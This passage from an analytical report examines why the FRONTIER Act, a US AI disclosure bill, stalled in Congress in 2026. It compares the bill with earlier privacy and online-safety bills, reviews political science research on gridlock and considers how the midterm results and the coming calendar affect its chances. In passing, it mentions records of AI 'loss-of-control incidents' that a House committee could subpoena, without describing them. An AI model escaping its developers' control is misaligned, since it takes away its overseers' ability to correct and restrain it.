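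No committee had voted on the FRONTIER Act by December 5. It had 11 co-sponsors in mid-November, up from five when it was introduced. Members can co-sponsor a bill without floor time, even during a recess. On November 5, while the Senate met for 29 seconds, House members added co-sponsors to other bills and introduced seven new ones. So the calendar can't explain why so few of the House's 435 members had signed on, although the sponsors may not have asked many. Trahan's plan to revise the bill also gave her colleagues a reason to wait.

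From December 7, the House had at most nine weekdays before its planned departure, and the Senate had ten before the target departure date in the U.S. Senate's *2026 Tentative Schedule*. Congress still had to fund the government by December 11 and finish the defense bill. Leaders had also postponed a farm bill and the renewal of lapsed surveillance programs until after the election, according to Semafor's *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business* (2026). With so little time left, a disclosure bill that had not had a markup could hardly become law except as part of one of the must-pass bills.

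### What stopped other technology bills?

Recent technology bills offer a rough test of whether lack of time is the usual problem. If it were, bills with months to spare should have done better than bills that reached a vote in December.

| Bill | Last major step in that Congress | Days left | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | House committee approved it 53–2, July 20, 2022 | 167 | State laws, enforcement |
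| American Privacy Rights Act | House committee canceled its markup, June 27, 2024 | 190 | Lawsuits, state laws, civil rights |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Senate passed it 91–3, July 30, 2024 | 157 | Duty of care and free speech |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Senate passed it without objection, December 3, 2024 | 31 | Little, within Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | Sponsors introduced it, July 23, 2026 | 164 | State laws, powers of officials |

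Congress had more than five months left to pass the 2022 privacy bill after its committee vote, and the same party controlled both chambers. Pelosi could have brought it to the floor at any time, including after the election, but she objected to its effect on California's privacy law. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill, also thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

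Negotiators tried again in April 2024, when Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released a new draft that would have overridden most state privacy laws and let individuals sue companies. House Republican leaders opposed it, and civil rights groups withdrew their support after the sponsors removed protections against discrimination. McMorris Rodgers canceled the markup minutes before it was due to start. The bill had 190 days left, more than any other in the table, but never came to a committee vote.

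The Kids Online Safety Act is the hardest case to judge. It would have required online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, such as the promotion of eating disorders. The Senate passed it overwhelmingly in the summer of a presidential election year, so the campaign did not prevent that vote. The House committee approved a weaker version in September. Johnson and other House Republicans feared that the duty of care would lead platforms to remove lawful speech, and some progressive groups had similar fears about material for gay and transgender teenagers. The sponsors were still changing the text in December to meet these objections.

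The dispute is the better explanation because Johnson had five months to call a vote and chose not to, although a few more weeks might have produced a compromise. The same idea of a duty of care, applied to AI developers and catastrophic risk, was one of the points the Cruz–Klobuchar negotiators had trouble defining in 2026.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act did run out of time. After the Senate passed it in December 2024, House leaders put it into a year-end spending package. The package collapsed after Trump and Elon Musk attacked it for reasons unrelated to the act, and the bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January, both chambers passed it by April, and Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. Running out of time delayed this agreed bill by about five months.

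Four bills can't establish a general rule, especially since these are well known. They also differ from AI disclosure bills in important ways. For example, the First Lady campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Still, if time had been the main obstacle to the privacy bills, a new Congress should have helped them as it helped the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the second attempt at a privacy law made less progress than the first.

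A shock can also speed up a bill in an election year. On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. President Biden signed a gun safety law 32 days later, less than five months before the midterms, after senators from both parties had negotiated it publicly. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on July 21, 2026, two days before the House left for five weeks. The senators already working on AI also had more than 32 days before the election, but they did not agree on a text. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because everyone immediately understood the horror of the Uvalde killings, while the break-in physically hurt nobody.

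### What political scientists have found

Research on Congress gives little support to the idea that election years prevent laws. Congress enacted 34 public laws in 2023 and 240 in the election year of 2024, more than half of those after the November vote. Most were minor, such as laws naming post offices. The increase is partly because bills take time to get through committees and their sponsors face a final deadline in the second year. Elections seem to push many laws into the weeks after the vote, so an AI bill delayed only by the campaign should start moving in November.

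Most bills fail in any year, with or without a recess. According to the Congressional Record, members of Congress introduced 5,069 bills in the first eight months of 2026, while 34 bills became public law.

Scholars disagree more about divided government, in which one party holds the presidency and the other controls at least one chamber of Congress. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) identified 267 major laws enacted from 1946 to 1990, using journalists' year-end reviews to find laws that seemed important at the time and later writing by policy experts to find those that had proved important. Congress passed an average of 12.8 major laws in each two-year period when one party held the presidency and both chambers, and 11.7 when control was divided. Mayhew found a clearer difference within presidential terms, with more major laws passed in the first half than in the second.

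Sarah Binder argued in *Stalemate* (2003) that a count of laws ignores the size of Congress's agenda. Passing 12 major laws is a better record when the country wants 20 than when it wants 40. Binder used New York Times editorials from 1947 onward to list the issues on the agenda, then checked which ones Congress had dealt with. By this measure, divided government did increase gridlock, as did a shortage of moderates and a wide gap between the views of the House and the Senate. She later found that Congress had left nearly three quarters of the most prominent issues unresolved in the early 2010s.

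Binder's measure fits AI disclosure better, because the question is whether Congress will deal with one particular issue on its agenda. But the measure relies on one newspaper's editors to decide what counts as an issue, and they may write most about the problems that Congress is already failing to solve.

In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee examined the stated priorities of congressional majority parties from 1985 to 2018 and interviewed members and senior staff about how laws get made. The majority failed on about half of its priorities, often because its own members disagreed. When it succeeded, it usually had substantial support from the other party, even when it controlled both chambers and the presidency.

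In 2025 and 2026, Republicans controlled the whole government and wanted a national rule on AI, but they were divided over the terms and offered Democrats too little. AI bills also get stuck in a Congress that often fails to do even its required work. When an interviewer asked why the House had left without acting on AI, McDaniel pointed out that Congress had not funded the government through its regular process since about the 2019 fiscal year.

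These studies can't show what would have happened to a particular bill if the House had stayed in session. They cover decades in which Congress worked differently, and they count very different kinds of laws. But each traces gridlock mainly to policy disagreements and the number of people who must consent, rather than to recesses.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, and Republicans won at least 173. Democrats will also hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so from January 2027 they will decide which bills come to a vote in both chambers. A Democratic Speaker can send the FRONTIER Act or its successor to the floor without waiting for a reluctant Republican committee chair, and can keep the House in session to debate it.

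Some of the new members campaigned on AI. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, won a House seat and wants federal transparency rules, independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protections, according to Crowell & Moring. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence. They will join Democrats who already disagree about how strictly to regulate AI.

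The result did not give Democrats enough votes to make law alone. They will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster and, if every member votes, 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel argued that whether Congress can change a law depends more on the members whose votes would break a filibuster or override a veto than on which party holds the majority. On AI, that means a group of Republican senators and Trump will matter more than the size of the Democratic majority.

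A bill could win Trump's signature if it gave him something he wanted. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March 2026 framework, but that it might be hard to do so and still satisfy their own voters. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute was more hopeful and saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress."

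Committees can also obtain some disclosures without passing a law. A subpoena doesn't need 60 Senate votes or the president's signature, and Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats and outside groups had listed AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects to investigate. A House committee could demand OpenAI's records of its loss-of-control incidents in February 2027, years before a new reporting law would produce comparable information. But the committee would learn only about that company's past, and other companies would have no duty to report anything until they were subpoenaed. A company could also delay for a long time by refusing to comply, because Congress usually relies on the Justice Department to prosecute contempt, and Trump appoints the attorney general.

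### The calendar of the next Congress

The new Congress begins at noon on Sunday, January 3, 2027, unless lawmakers choose another day by law (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce their AI bills, and committees will spend part of the winter choosing members and hiring staff. Markups could realistically begin in the spring.

The easiest period for a contested bill would probably run from then until the end of 2027. Members will have an August recess but no general election that year. But presidential candidates will already be campaigning, and the first primaries will follow early in 2028. Congress will then have a short summer session and a long October recess, as in 2026, followed by another lame-duck session. That Congress ends on January 3, 2029, and Trump's term ends 17 days later.

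That last date gives Democrats another reason to wait. If they expect to win the presidency in 2028, they can hope to pass a stronger disclosure law in 2029 without facing Trump's veto. By waiting, they would risk losing the Senate or the House in the same election and would leave the country without a federal rule for two more years. Republicans would expect to get less from a Democratic president, so they should become more willing to bargain as 2028 approaches, though they had a similar incentive in 2026 and did not act on it.

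State laws will change the negotiations in the meantime. Once New York's and Illinois's laws are fully in force, developers will have paid for compliance staff, auditors and reporting systems, so a federal law with the same duties would cost them less than it would have in 2026. Officials and safety groups in those states may also be even less willing to let Congress replace programs that are already working.
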